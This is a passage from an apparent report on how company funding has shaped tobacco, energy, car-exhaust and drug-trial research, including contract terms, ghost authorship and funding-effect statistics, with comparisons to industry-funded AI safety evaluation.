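After the consortium closed, Philip Morris still wanted what the group had provided, and it started its own program between the settlement and the ruling. The External Research Program began in 2000 and spent about $200 million over eight years on some 470 projects at 60 medical schools. Three of its six advisory board members had been affiliated with the Center for Indoor Air Research.

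Universities and journals argued over whether to keep accepting tobacco money. In the 1990s the biologist Sydney Brenner set up an institute with Philip Morris's money and changed its name, partly to remove any suspicion that the company controlled it, according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*. Some universities now refuse tobacco money altogether. So do several journals, including *PLOS Medicine* since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013, according to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*.

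The biggest recent dispute began in 2017, when Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its president was Derek Yach, who had helped lead the World Health Organization's work on tobacco control. Yach argued that a billion people still smoked, that governments spent little on helping them quit, and that the foundation's rules protected its research from the company's influence. The World Health Organization told governments not to work with the foundation. In January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada, including those at Harvard and Johns Hopkins, said they would not take the foundation's money.

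The critics had two good arguments. First, the foundation promoted research on switching smokers to other nicotine products, and Philip Morris International was selling one, a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it. This research might save lives, but it also suited the funder best. Second, a formal firewall did not stop the company from cutting its pledge in 2020. Tess Legg and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* (2019) that the foundation spent more on communications than on research grants in 2018.

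Philip Morris International made a final payment of $122.5 million to the foundation in 2023, and the two then ended their agreement. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and says it will accept no more tobacco money. Its critics reply that it is still funded by the last payment. Both statements are true, but they don't settle whether a foundation becomes independent when the payments stop or when it has spent the money.

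### How far the comparison with AI goes

The bodies resemble each other most in how they began. Companies under public pressure set up a joint organisation, promised research in the public interest and recruited respected academics. Voluntary promises also played a similar part. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company shows that the companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments did not work, but valued them for heading off laws and improving access to ministers. No comparable document has come out about AI companies, but the public had not seen the tobacco companies' documents in 1989 either, so the lack of one is little evidence of what AI executives think.

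The biggest difference between tobacco companies and AI developers is what they say about harm. Tobacco companies denied for decades what their own staff believed, whereas AI developers report some of their models' dangerous abilities and failures, and the Frontier Model Forum exists to deal with severe risks. A company that admits a danger has less use for a research body that casts doubt on it. It could still use a research body to steer attention, for example by funding research on how criminals misuse its models but little on how its own decisions make misuse easier.

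AI also has large benefits that cigarettes lacked, and companies can make it safer while still selling it. The only remedy that worked for cigarettes was for people to smoke less. An academic who helps an AI company fix a fault may therefore serve both the public and the company. A ban on all company money makes sense for tobacco research, but in AI it would prevent much more useful work.

The research also differs, in a way that favors the AI Safety Fund. The council's ordinary grants seldom paid for research on cigarettes, while the Fund's call on AI agents was for research on the kind of product the companies make.

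However, AI researchers who need more than an ordinary account have worse access to what they study than the scientists who studied smoking did. Epidemiologists questioned smokers, counted deaths and proved that cigarettes kill, all without needing the companies' permission. Although tobacco companies could pay to spread doubt, they could not stop Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill from writing to 60,000 British doctors in 1951 to ask whether they smoked.

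## What have energy and car companies' university programmes produced?

Energy companies have paid for a lot of university research on cleaner technology, and much of it seems sound. The tobacco council mostly paid for work that had little to do with cigarettes, while the big energy programmes funded research on solutions to a problem that their sponsors' products cause. Any bias in the energy programmes is therefore more likely to be in which solutions were studied than in what the research found. The record looks worse where companies paid academics to study the harm itself.

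### Four large programmes

When Stanford University set up its Global Climate and Energy Project in 2002, companies planned to put in up to $225 million over ten years. Stanford said this equalled its total company-sponsored research funding for the previous ten years. ExxonMobil planned to give up to $100 million, General Electric $50 million and the oil services firm Schlumberger $25 million. Toyota became the fourth sponsor.

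The sponsors held all four votes on the project's management committee, where Stanford's director had a seat but no vote. The committee approved the budget, made the final choice of projects and decided which discoveries to patent, according to *Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn, 2010), a report for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress. The first round of grants went to hydrogen, advanced combustion, underground storage of carbon dioxide and comparisons between technologies.

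Researchers could not use the money to study climate change. This troubled some professors and students because they thought ExxonMobil had long tried to deny the science. Sally Benson, a later director of the project, replied that energy technology needed big advances and that fundamental research is what universities do best. The companies also got publicity. An advertisement in the *New York Times* carried Stanford's seal and the signature of the project's director at the time, and many people on campus thought it implied that climate science was still unsettled. ExxonMobil later said it had contributed more than $100 million in total, and it promised $20 million to the project's successor.

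BP made the largest single commitment. In 2007 it promised $500 million over ten years for the Energy Biosciences Institute, which the University of California at Berkeley ran with the University of Illinois and a federal laboratory. The institute worked mainly on turning plants such as miscanthus, a tall grass, into fuel. Washburn estimated that this would be about 0.26% of BP's profits over the decade.

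Berkeley had proposed a governing board with three academic votes and two for BP. The final contract gave each side four, so BP could veto any decision, including the final choice of projects. BP also ran its own closed laboratories in the same building.

The contract protected the institute from a sudden withdrawal for only three years. In 2015 BP used an option to cut that year's funding by nearly a third and funding for later years by more. IPBiz's *BP pulls plug on funding UC/Berkeley biofuel work* (2015) relays an estimate that about 150 researchers, students and support staff would lose their jobs. Investigate Midwest put the total cut at $75 million and reported that BP was looking for ways to leave parts of its own biofuel business.

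BP funded Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative from 2000 to 2025, and the university's researchers alone decided how to spend the money. Its founders, Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow, published one of the best-known papers in climate policy in *Science* in 2004. The paper divided the job of holding emissions steady for 50 years into seven "wedges". Each wedge is a measure that starts from nothing and grows steadily over the 50 years until it avoids a billion tonnes of carbon a year, for a total of 25 billion tonnes.

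Some of the suggested wedges, such as replacing coal with gas and storing carbon underground, suited BP. Others, such as more efficient cars and less driving, would have reduced its sales. This is decent evidence that the researchers had real freedom.

But their freedom did not stop BP from using Princeton's name. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2017 a public relations firm advised BP that the university could help in "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon". Documents that came out of a congressional investigation in 2024 showed that BP wanted to promote gas as "a friend to renewables" and considered paying for studies at Princeton and Imperial College London to do so. A researcher can therefore work independently and still be a legitimacy provider in the company's publicity.

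Princeton continued to accept BP's money after its trustees voted in 2022 to cut ties with ExxonMobil. In Opperman (2025), *Princeton’s Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership*, Pacala said a reason for ending the partnership was that BP had once been ahead of other oil companies on climate but no longer was. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton and BP agree to end 25-year funding for Carbon Mitigation Initiative* reports that the initiative's work will continue with other funding, but some researchers will not have their contracts renewed.

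The MIT Energy Initiative also took large donations from oil and gas companies. Its 2011 report *The Future of Natural Gas* called gas a bridge to a low-carbon future, and a US Senate committee held a hearing on it. Fossil fuel companies helped fund the report, and several of its authors had financial ties to the industry.

The report's argument seemed reasonable, since a power station that burns gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide as one that burns coal. But leaks weaken the argument, because natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the climate at least 28 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Satellites have since shown that more of it escapes than people had thought. The report's conclusion may have been a fair reading of the evidence in 2011, but it was also the one its sponsors would have wanted.

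### What the contracts allowed

Washburn wanted to know what companies could do under such agreements if they chose to. She identified more than 55 large ones and obtained ten, mostly through public records requests, which means that the sample consists largely of state universities. Two lawyers then checked each contract against 17 questions. The main results were these:

| What the lawyers looked for | Contracts without it |
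|---|---|
| An academic majority on the main governing body | 9 of 10 |
| A requirement for impartial peer review of projects | 9 of 10 |
| University control over the choice of projects | 8 of 10 |
| A clear procedure for applying for money | 8 of 10 |
| A guaranteed right to publish | 1 of 10 |
| A limit of 60 days on publication delays | 10 of 10 |

Arizona State University was the exception on most of these points because it had agreed its projects with BP in advance and had none left to select. Companies fully controlled the governing body in four of the ten alliances. Only Chevron's contract with the Colorado School of Mines failed on the right to publish, and it let the company delay a student's thesis for up to a year. The 60-day limit is the longest delay that the US National Institutes of Health generally recommends to give a sponsor time to file for a patent.

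Publication was the best-protected kind of independence, and most professors who took this money could eventually publish their findings. They had the least independence in choosing what to study.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2010), the universities objected as soon as the report came out. Graham Fleming, Berkeley's vice chancellor for research, said that Washburn had judged the institute by its contract and ignored how it worked from day to day. He said that outside experts reviewed proposals and that the university's own conflict-of-interest rules applied to everyone. Benson said that independent peer review was central to how Stanford's project chose its grants, and that sponsors could delay a paper for at most 60 days. Scott Tinker, who ran a consortium of ten energy companies at the University of Texas, said the sponsors had no say in the results.

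Washburn's lawyers answered that a university can drop a voluntary practice at any time. Both sides have a point. Universities and sponsors can rely on custom while they agree, but the contract decides what happens when a sponsor wants something else, as when BP made cuts in 2015.

Counting the contracts equally is also misleading, because Berkeley's and Stanford's together made up nearly nine-tenths of the $833 million. Both were better than the typical contract in some ways. Academics had a large majority on the Berkeley committee that recommended projects to the board. In 2008, Stanford's sponsors gave up their exclusive five-year hold on inventions.

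Even Berkeley's academic majority was less independent than it looked. In July 2010, 10 of the committee's 11 academics were leading projects that BP paid for. Fleming said that members left the room when the committee discussed their own proposals. That prevented the most obvious abuse, but members still judged rival proposals for the same money. One early member, the energy researcher Dan Kammen, decided not to apply for BP's money while he served.

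The institute's director, Chris Somerville, had founded two biofuel companies. Before taking the job, he gave up his controlling positions in them, which Berkeley had not required, but kept his shares. Four months later BP bought a stake in one of the companies, Mendel Biotechnology, which was working on some of the same plants as the institute. Washburn found no evidence that this changed any decision.

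### Which solutions the companies paid for

Seven of Washburn's ten contracts were mainly about biofuels. Two more were about finding or extracting oil and gas, and only Stanford's covered a wider range of low-carbon technologies. Biofuels may well be useful, especially for aircraft, but they require an oil company to change less than most alternatives do. It can blend them into petrol and sell them at its existing filling stations, whereas it would lose customers to electric cars.

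Hiltner and colleagues found similar patterns when they reviewed 35 publications on fossil fuel companies' ties to universities in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In one study they describe, the anthropologist Bret Gustafson looked at 82 publications from energy centres at Rice and Oxford that had fossil fuel sponsors. Seventy-four dealt with financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, and five with renewable energy. In another, Laurie Adkin looked at energy and environmental researchers with government grants at two universities in Alberta, Canada's main oil province. She found that 52% worked on topics related to fossil fuels and 15% on renewable energy, biofuels or efficiency.

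These numbers are consistent with sponsors shaping research topics, but they don't prove it. A centre that specialises in oil markets will attract oil companies whether or not the companies influence its research. Adkin's researchers were spending public money, so the Canadian government had made much the same choice as the companies, perhaps because the local economy depends on oil.

Company money also matters more when public money is short. Adjusted for inflation, US government spending on energy research averaged $3.6 billion a year from 1993 to 2006, compared with $9 billion in 1979. In a field that small, a sponsor with a few hundred million dollars can noticeably change what a generation of students learns to do.

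The literature is thin and rather one-sided. Campaign groups, students and faculty wrote 21 of the 35 publications, and almost all of those recommend limits on the industry's involvement. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* reports that researchers reviewed about 14,000 peer-reviewed articles on research funding, bias and conflicts of interest across all industries and found only seven that discussed fossil fuels.

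The industry also tried to use its money to create doubt about climate change. A leaked 1998 strategy memo from the American Petroleum Institute advised building relationships with scientists whose work supported the institute's case against quick action. The big campus programmes were a different kind of spending, but a company could fund both at once.

### Do funded centres write more kindly about gas?

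In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (2022), Almond, Du and Papp tried to measure how funding affects what energy centres write. They compared 26 university centres in the United States, Britain and Canada, sorted them by main donors as far as public information allowed, and collected sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. The sample came from 1,706 reports published from 2009 to 2020, according to Gizmodo.

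A program called VADER scored the 1,168,194 sentences. It looks up each word in a list that people have rated as positive or negative, makes adjustments for words such as "not" and "very", adds up the ratings to get a total s, and converts that to a score between −1 and 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

A sentence with one word rated +2 scores 0.46, and a sentence with three such words scores 0.84.

Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel companies, including those at MIT, Stanford and Columbia, wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy. Their tone on gas was as favourable as that of the American Gas Association, which promotes it. Centres less dependent on this funding wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. Only 23% of the reports from MIT, Stanford and Columbia disclosed their funders.

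Jason Bordoff, who directs the Columbia centre, and his colleague Geoffrey Heal disputed nearly all of this in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). Their centre was one of those under criticism, so they had an interest in the answer, but several of their objections are good. They point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" gets a very positive score. They had ChatGPT judge the attitude to gas in 1,556 sentences from Columbia's reports, and it rated 24% as positive, compared with 68% for VADER. About a third of the "sentences" were scraps of tables, footnotes and page headers. The passage with the second most positive score in Columbia's reports was a list of references about Chinese gas imports.

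A crude measure can still detect a real difference if its mistakes are the same for every centre. In that comment, Bordoff and Heal re-scored only Columbia's text. Their re-scoring shows that the scores are unreliable, but not that the gap between the centres would disappear if the other centres' text were re-scored too.

Two of their other objections are stronger. Centres with less fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively about oil than heavily funded ones did, and most of the sponsors earn far more from oil than from gas. If funding led centres to write more favourably about sponsors' products, the heavily funded centres should have been more positive about oil too. One possible reply is that only gas's climate reputation was still in dispute, but that is a guess.

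The centres also study different subjects, which weakens the comparison. Several of the less funded ones work mainly on climate and sustainability, while Columbia's writes about energy markets and geopolitics, including Russia's cuts in gas supplies to Europe. Reports on these subjects would discuss gas differently whoever paid for them. But sponsors may choose centres by subject, preferring those that study gas as a commodity to those that study it as a pollutant.

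Almond and colleagues acknowledged that they had no causal evidence, as Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025) notes. In September 2025, Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* announced a further paper, which concludes that the 2022 analysis does not show that funding influenced Columbia's research. The safest reading is that heavily funded centres write about gas differently, but nobody has yet established why.

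### When companies paid to study the harm

The work looked more like the tobacco companies' special projects when a sponsor's liability was at stake. In 1994 a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. While it appealed, Exxon paid academics to write articles against such awards. Hiltner and colleagues summarise a study by the legal scholar Shireen Barday, who found that articles with corporate funding argued against punitive damages, while those with university or government funding overwhelmingly defended them. Exxon's lawyers cited the articles without mentioning who had paid for them. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2008, it declined to rely on the research because Exxon had funded it, though it still cut the damages.

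In the car industry, Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW founded the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, known by its German initials, EUGT. The parts maker Bosch also contributed. Mother Jones' *German Automakers Funded Tests That Exposed Humans to Toxic Car Exhaust Pollutants* (2018) explained how evidence that exhaust fumes were harmless could have helped the carmakers keep European tax breaks for diesel fuel.

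EUGT commissioned two studies that later caused a scandal. In one of them, conducted in 2013, researchers at the university hospital in Aachen had 25 healthy volunteers breathe nitrogen dioxide, a gas found in diesel exhaust, for three hours. An ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers found no ill effects. Thomas Kraus, the professor responsible, told a news agency that EUGT had not interfered in any way, according to DW's *German clinic defends auto firms' NO2 test ethics* (2018). The hospital said the study was about the safety of workers such as welders and had nothing to do with diesel cars.

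That defence is plausible, and the doses were higher than people normally breathe outdoors. But exposing 25 healthy people for three hours cannot show what years of traffic fumes do to a child with asthma, so a carmaker that wanted reassuring results would have had little reason to interfere.

In the other study, in 2014, a private laboratory rather than a university exposed ten monkeys to exhaust from an old Ford pickup and a recent Volkswagen. The laboratory, the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in New Mexico, had also done animal experiments for a respected study of newer diesel engines under the Health Effects Institute, which the US government and the vehicle industry jointly fund.

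DieselNet's *Volkswagen animal tests* found no indication that the industry's money had biased EUGT's research. The monkey study was still worthless. According to BioEdge, Volkswagen supplied a car with software that made it emit far less pollution in a test than on the road, so the researchers were measuring the wrong exhaust. Even with the cleaner exhaust, they reached no firm conclusion.

The companies decided in late 2016 to dissolve EUGT, about a year after Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests became public, and it closed in 2017. The press reported the experiments only in January 2018, so public anger about them did not cause the closure. The German government condemned the experiments, Daimler said it was appalled, BMW said it had not taken part, and Volkswagen suspended its head of external relations.

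The rigged car is the detail that matters most for AI, because a scientist with money, a free choice of method and a right to publish can still get a useless result if the company chooses which version of the product to hand over. Meta did something milder when it entered a customised Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena. An evaluator can guard against this by testing the version that customers use, as the researchers who exposed Volkswagen did when they measured its cars on the road.

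## What does the pharmaceutical record show about academics in company trials?

Academics in drug company trials mostly recruit patients, advise on the design and put their names on the paper, while the company or its contractors usually analyse the data. Company-funded trials also favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. The evidence on both points is stronger than the evidence from tobacco or energy, because thousands of trials share a basic form and most of the papers declare who paid.

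### How a company trial works

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparator, which is a placebo or an existing treatment, and compares how the groups do. The company usually starts by writing a protocol, which sets who may join, what dose they get and which outcome counts as success. Doctors at university hospitals and clinics recruit and treat the patients, and send the records to a database that the company often owns. Statisticians then analyse the data, and someone writes the paper. Companies also hire contract research organisations, which are commercial firms that run parts of a trial.

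*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined how academics and companies divided the work in 200 late-stage trials. These were the most recent trials in leading medical journals that companies had funded entirely and that had at least one academic author.

| Part of the trial | Company took part | Academics took part |
|---|---|---|
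| Design | 92% | 84% |
| Data analysis | 73% | 40% |
| Writing the paper | 87% | 99% |

An academic was the first author of 98% of the papers, but no academic took part in the analysis in about half of the trials. Academics ran only eight of the 200 trials without help from the company or a contract research organisation.

Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials, 303 of them funded only by companies. In 37% of those 303, only company analysts worked on the data. Other researchers could get the data immediately for only one of the 303, compared with 15 of the other 297.

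### What the academics said about it

Rasmussen and colleagues also surveyed the lead academic on each of the 200 trials they studied, and 80 responded. Sixty-seven were working with the company again or would do so, nine reported disagreements, and three said the company had delayed publication. Twenty-nine said academics had the final say on the design.

Some academics had clearly influenced the trials. One group insisted on a placebo arm because they needed it to judge the drug's safety, and the company, which had not wanted one, gave way. Another respondent would have been happy for the paper to list the academics only as investigators, because "these are studies done by the company".

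The contracts gave companies more power than some signatories realised. Eight academics pointed out that their agreements let the company comment on the paper but not approve it. But company employees were co-authors of the papers from six of those trials, and every co-author has to approve the final text. One of these academics had also disagreed with the company about what the paper should say.

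Access to data was similarly ambiguous. Sixty-three of the 80 said they could see the whole dataset. But one explained that the company had run every analysis the academics asked for inside its own database, and that they could not enter it. Three papers stated that the authors "vouch for the data", but the lead academic on each told the researchers that he or she had not had access to all of it. These academics had the kind of "independence by permission" that Michael Wagner saw in Meta's election research.

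The survey probably makes these collaborations look better than they were. Of the 200 lead academics, 83% had financial ties to the company beyond the trial itself. In *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, Rasmussen and Lundh (2018) add that a few had since taken full-time jobs in industry and declined to take part for that reason. Respondents valued the grants, the papers in famous journals and the recognition from colleagues, and they would risk losing these if they fell out with the company.

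### Ghosts and guests

A ghost author does substantial work on a paper without being named, and a guest author is named without having done enough to deserve it. The main concern in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* is papers that have both, where a company's hired writer prepares the text and a professor signs it. A professional writer is much less of a problem when the academics control the data and the final analysis, and the paper acknowledges the writer.

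*Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) measured ghost authorship by comparing trial protocols with the published papers for 44 company trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 33 of the 44, the paper did not mention someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the manuscript, even in the acknowledgements. The missing person was nearly always a statistician. None of the protocols gave the trial doctors a part in the data analysis.

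In 2005 Jeffrey Lisse of the University of Arizona, the first author of a paper on Merck's painkiller Vioxx, told *The New York Times* that Merck had designed and run the trial, written the first draft, and then sent it to him for editing. Merck's chief scientist had described such trials as small marketing studies that were "intellectually redundant". Lisse mainly gave the trial legitimacy, since it would have gone ahead in much the same way without him.

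Ghost authorship has probably become less common. Rasmussen and colleagues found it in 17 of their 80 trials, although they relied on lead authors who did not always know who had done the work. One could not say who had written the first draft. Company employees were named as authors on 64% of papers in the Copenhagen sample and 87% in the newer one, which is an improvement because readers can at least see that the company took part.

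### What medical schools would sign

In 2000 the company Immune Response began a $7 million legal action against the University of California, San Francisco, after researchers there published disappointing results for its experimental AIDS vaccine. The researchers had refused to include the company's statistical analysis in the paper, and the company had withheld some of the data. The case ended only after the university filed a counterclaim, arguing that the contract allowed the researchers to publish.

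Michelle Mello and colleagues then asked the officials who negotiate these contracts at American medical schools what they would accept. They published the answers from 107 schools in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005. Nearly all the schools protected the right to publish. According to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*, 93% would refuse a contract that let a company stop researchers from publishing negative results. They were much more divided about other clauses:

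| Clause | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company drafts the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| The company inserts its own statistical analysis | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| The company bars researchers from sharing data after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

So a school could defend its professors' right to publish and still let the company write what they published. Croasdale (2005), in *Drug trial agreements called into question*, described such concessions as what schools gave in return for sponsors' money. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005), Mello wanted schools to tell each other more about their contracts so that they could agree on standards. Companies can more easily persuade a school to accept a bad clause if it doesn't know what its rivals accept.

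Academics' access to data was also limited. In an earlier survey by Duke Health, only 1% of the typical medical school's contracts for multi-site trials guaranteed authors independent access to all the data. The figure was 50% for schools that coordinated a whole trial. Most other schools secured only their own patients' data, which cannot show whether the drug worked overall.

Both surveys are about 20 years old, and the terms an official would accept in principle may differ from those the school signs. But the pattern matches the energy contracts Washburn collected, most of which guaranteed publication while leaving other important decisions to the companies.

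### How often the results favour the sponsor

Cochrane, an international non-profit that reviews medical evidence, publishes the standard estimate of the funding effect, the tendency of company-funded studies to favour the funder. The current version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues, combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

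Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this second finding as low in quality.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 independent trials find that a kind of drug works. At a ratio of 1.27, about 64 out of 100 company trials would find the same. If 50 independent trials also reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 67 company trials did. A doctor reading the 64 favourable company trials should expect that about 14 of them would have come out differently at the independent rate, but could not tell which ones. The ratio of 1.27 cannot hold if 80 out of 100 independent trials are favourable, because multiplying 80 by 1.27 gives more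 than 100.

The conclusions of company studies were also more generous than their results supported. They agreed with the results 83% as often as the conclusions of other studies did.

Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks of trial quality, known as "risk of bias" checks, could not explain the gap. The checks cover how the trial assigned patients to groups, whether it hid from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the paper reported all the planned outcomes. Company trials did about as well as others on most of the checks and better on blinding. When the review came out, Bero told the University of Sydney (2017) that reviewers needed tools that took the source of funding into account.

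### Where the gap comes from

A risk-of-bias check starts from a finished paper, so it misses unpublished trials and choices that a company makes before a trial begins.

A new drug looks better against a weak competitor than against a strong one. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that makers of psychiatric drugs tended to test them against weaker competitors. To remove this effect, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against the same competitors under different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with other funding.

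On average, a drug outperformed the other treatments in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by its manufacturer added another 0.17, which made the drug look 49% more effective.

If a company's trial gives a rival drug at too low a dose, the drug will look weak, and if the dose is too high, it will cause more side effects. Trials of St John's wort, a herbal remedy, show how hard such choices are to judge. An independent review in 1996 concluded that it helped with mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found no benefit in major depression. The Pfizer-backed researchers reasonably complained that the earlier trials had given the comparison drugs at inadequate doses. Their critics replied, also reasonably, that Pfizer's trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's supporters did not expect it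 to help.

In Oostrom's data, differences in dose, trial length and patients explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect. That estimate is very uncertain, and Oostrom could measure only some features of trial design.

In drug trials, companies and academics often track something quick to measure, such as cholesterol, instead of what patients care about, such as whether they have a stroke. A drug can improve the quick measure and do little for the patient. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 18% of diabetes trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients.

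**Unpublished trials** seem to be the main reason for the sponsorship effect. In Oostrom's sample, good results for a company-backed drug were much more likely to be published than poor ones, while for other drugs the link between good results and publication was weak. Oostrom also checked 163 antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in the sample. If the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that Oostrom could see, they would account for between half and nine-tenths of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many are missing. Oostrom acknowledges that this estimate is rough, but the effect was also smaller among trials registered in advance, which supports the same explanation.

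An academic author can't do much about a trial that goes unpublished. Even if everyone who worked on the 12 favourable Effexor studies was scrupulous, a reader who saw only published work would still get too favourable an impression of the drug if less favourable trials had been left out.

### The case for company trials

Company trials are often well conducted, as the results on blinding suggest, and companies can be open about their trial plans. Siena and colleagues found the full protocol for 92% of trials funded only by companies, compared with 72% of the others.

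Comparisons by funder can also be unfair because companies and governments pay for different kinds of trial. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes a study in which 85% of company trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50% of government ones. The company trials tended to be later-stage, when the weakest drugs have usually dropped out. Oostrom likewise found that companies paid for trials of more effective drugs than governments and academics did. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars only on its best candidates should succeed more often.

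A fairer method is to compare trials that address the same question. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, did this with 2,725 trials that earlier researchers had grouped by question. They used a ratio of odds ratios, which is below 1 when company-funded trials report larger benefits than other trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, and the confidence interval (0.85 to 1.06) included 1, which would mean no difference.

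The result was different in studies that had classified trials by the risk of funder influence. The ratio was 0.88, so high-risk trials exaggerated the benefit by about 12% on average. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 untreated patients have a heart attack and a drug actually halves the odds. About 11 out of 100 treated patients would then have one, but the exaggerated trials would show about 10. That error is small for one patient, but it could decide which of two similar drugs a health service buys.

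*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 from a larger project. That ratio came from only about a fifth of the data and was not the main analysis.

These studies weaken the simple claim that company money distorts results, but they don't rule out the most important ways it could do so. Comparing trials of the same question removes the effect of the company's choice of question, which is one of the main ways it can help its product. The method also can't include unpublished trials. Lundh is a co-author of the Cochrane review, the survey of academics and both of Nejstgaard's papers, so much of this literature comes from a small circle of researchers. To their credit, they published a weaker result than their earlier work had suggested.

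*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol. Company-sponsored experiments found smaller benefits, although they were still somewhat more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. One possible reason for the smaller estimates is that a company has a strong interest in accurate results when it is deciding whether to pay for human trials. Its interest changes when the results are meant for doctors and regulators.

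### What carries over to AI

That difference probably applies to AI companies too. A developer needs honest internal tests to know what its model can do, but has less reason to publish bad results. Some developers tested many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena and published only the best score, much as drug companies withheld unfavourable trials. Medical journals now expect researchers to register a trial before it starts, but AI evaluation has no general equivalent. Readers of a good benchmark score therefore can't tell how many tests came before it.

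The choice of comparator and outcome also affects the results of AI safety tests, as it does in drug trials. AILuminate's grades depend on which system serves as the reference. Khan and colleagues argue that developers of medical AI rely too much on accuracy scores, which do not show whether patients end up better off. A safety benchmark has the same weakness if a chatbot can pass it and still help someone do harm in a longer conversation.

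The size of the funding effect in drug trials does not carry over to AI safety tests. The ratio of 1.27 is about whether a product works, but most AI safety tests are about whether a product is dangerous. Cochrane found only four papers on harms, and the estimate of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show even the direction of the effect. The problem could well be worse for safety tests, because a badly designed one tends to miss the danger, which helps the company, whereas a badly designed trial of a drug's benefits tends to miss the benefit, which hurts it.

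Regulators give medicine a protection that AI mostly lacks. A company must normally submit its trials to a regulator before it can sell a drug, so officials see more than the published paper. Ten of the academics in Rasmussen's survey said a regulator had the main say over some part of the trial's design.

Outsiders can repeat AI tests more easily than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, so few people can check one by running it again. A professor with an ordinary account can rerun many chatbot tests in a day if the questions are public and the company still offers the same version of the model.

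Professors of medicine, however, have more bargaining power than academics who work with AI developers. Drug companies need patients, and university hospitals have them, so medical schools that agreed on common terms could make it hard for companies to get contracts with bad terms for academics. An AI developer can test its model without a university, and if a professor refuses its terms, the company can ask someone else.

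## How can funding change findings when every researcher is honest?

A company can change what a field concludes without anyone cheating, by funding researchers whose methods already suit it or by publicising only the results it likes. These strategies may help explain why company drug trials favour the sponsor even though they do well on the usual quality checks. Philosophers of science have built simple computer models of both strategies, which can show that the effect is possible and what it depends on, but not how large it is in any real field.

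### Funding the methods that suit the company

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) takes its main example from heart medicine. In the late 1970s, many doctors believed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

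Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. One of them, Robert Winkle, lost his contracts after he noticed possible deadly side effects. Those who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised the US drug regulator. By the mid-1980s, researchers without company money were also using heartbeat counts as a quick measure. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

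Morganroth held the same views before he took company money, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, because the companies chose among opinions researchers already held and did not need to change any.

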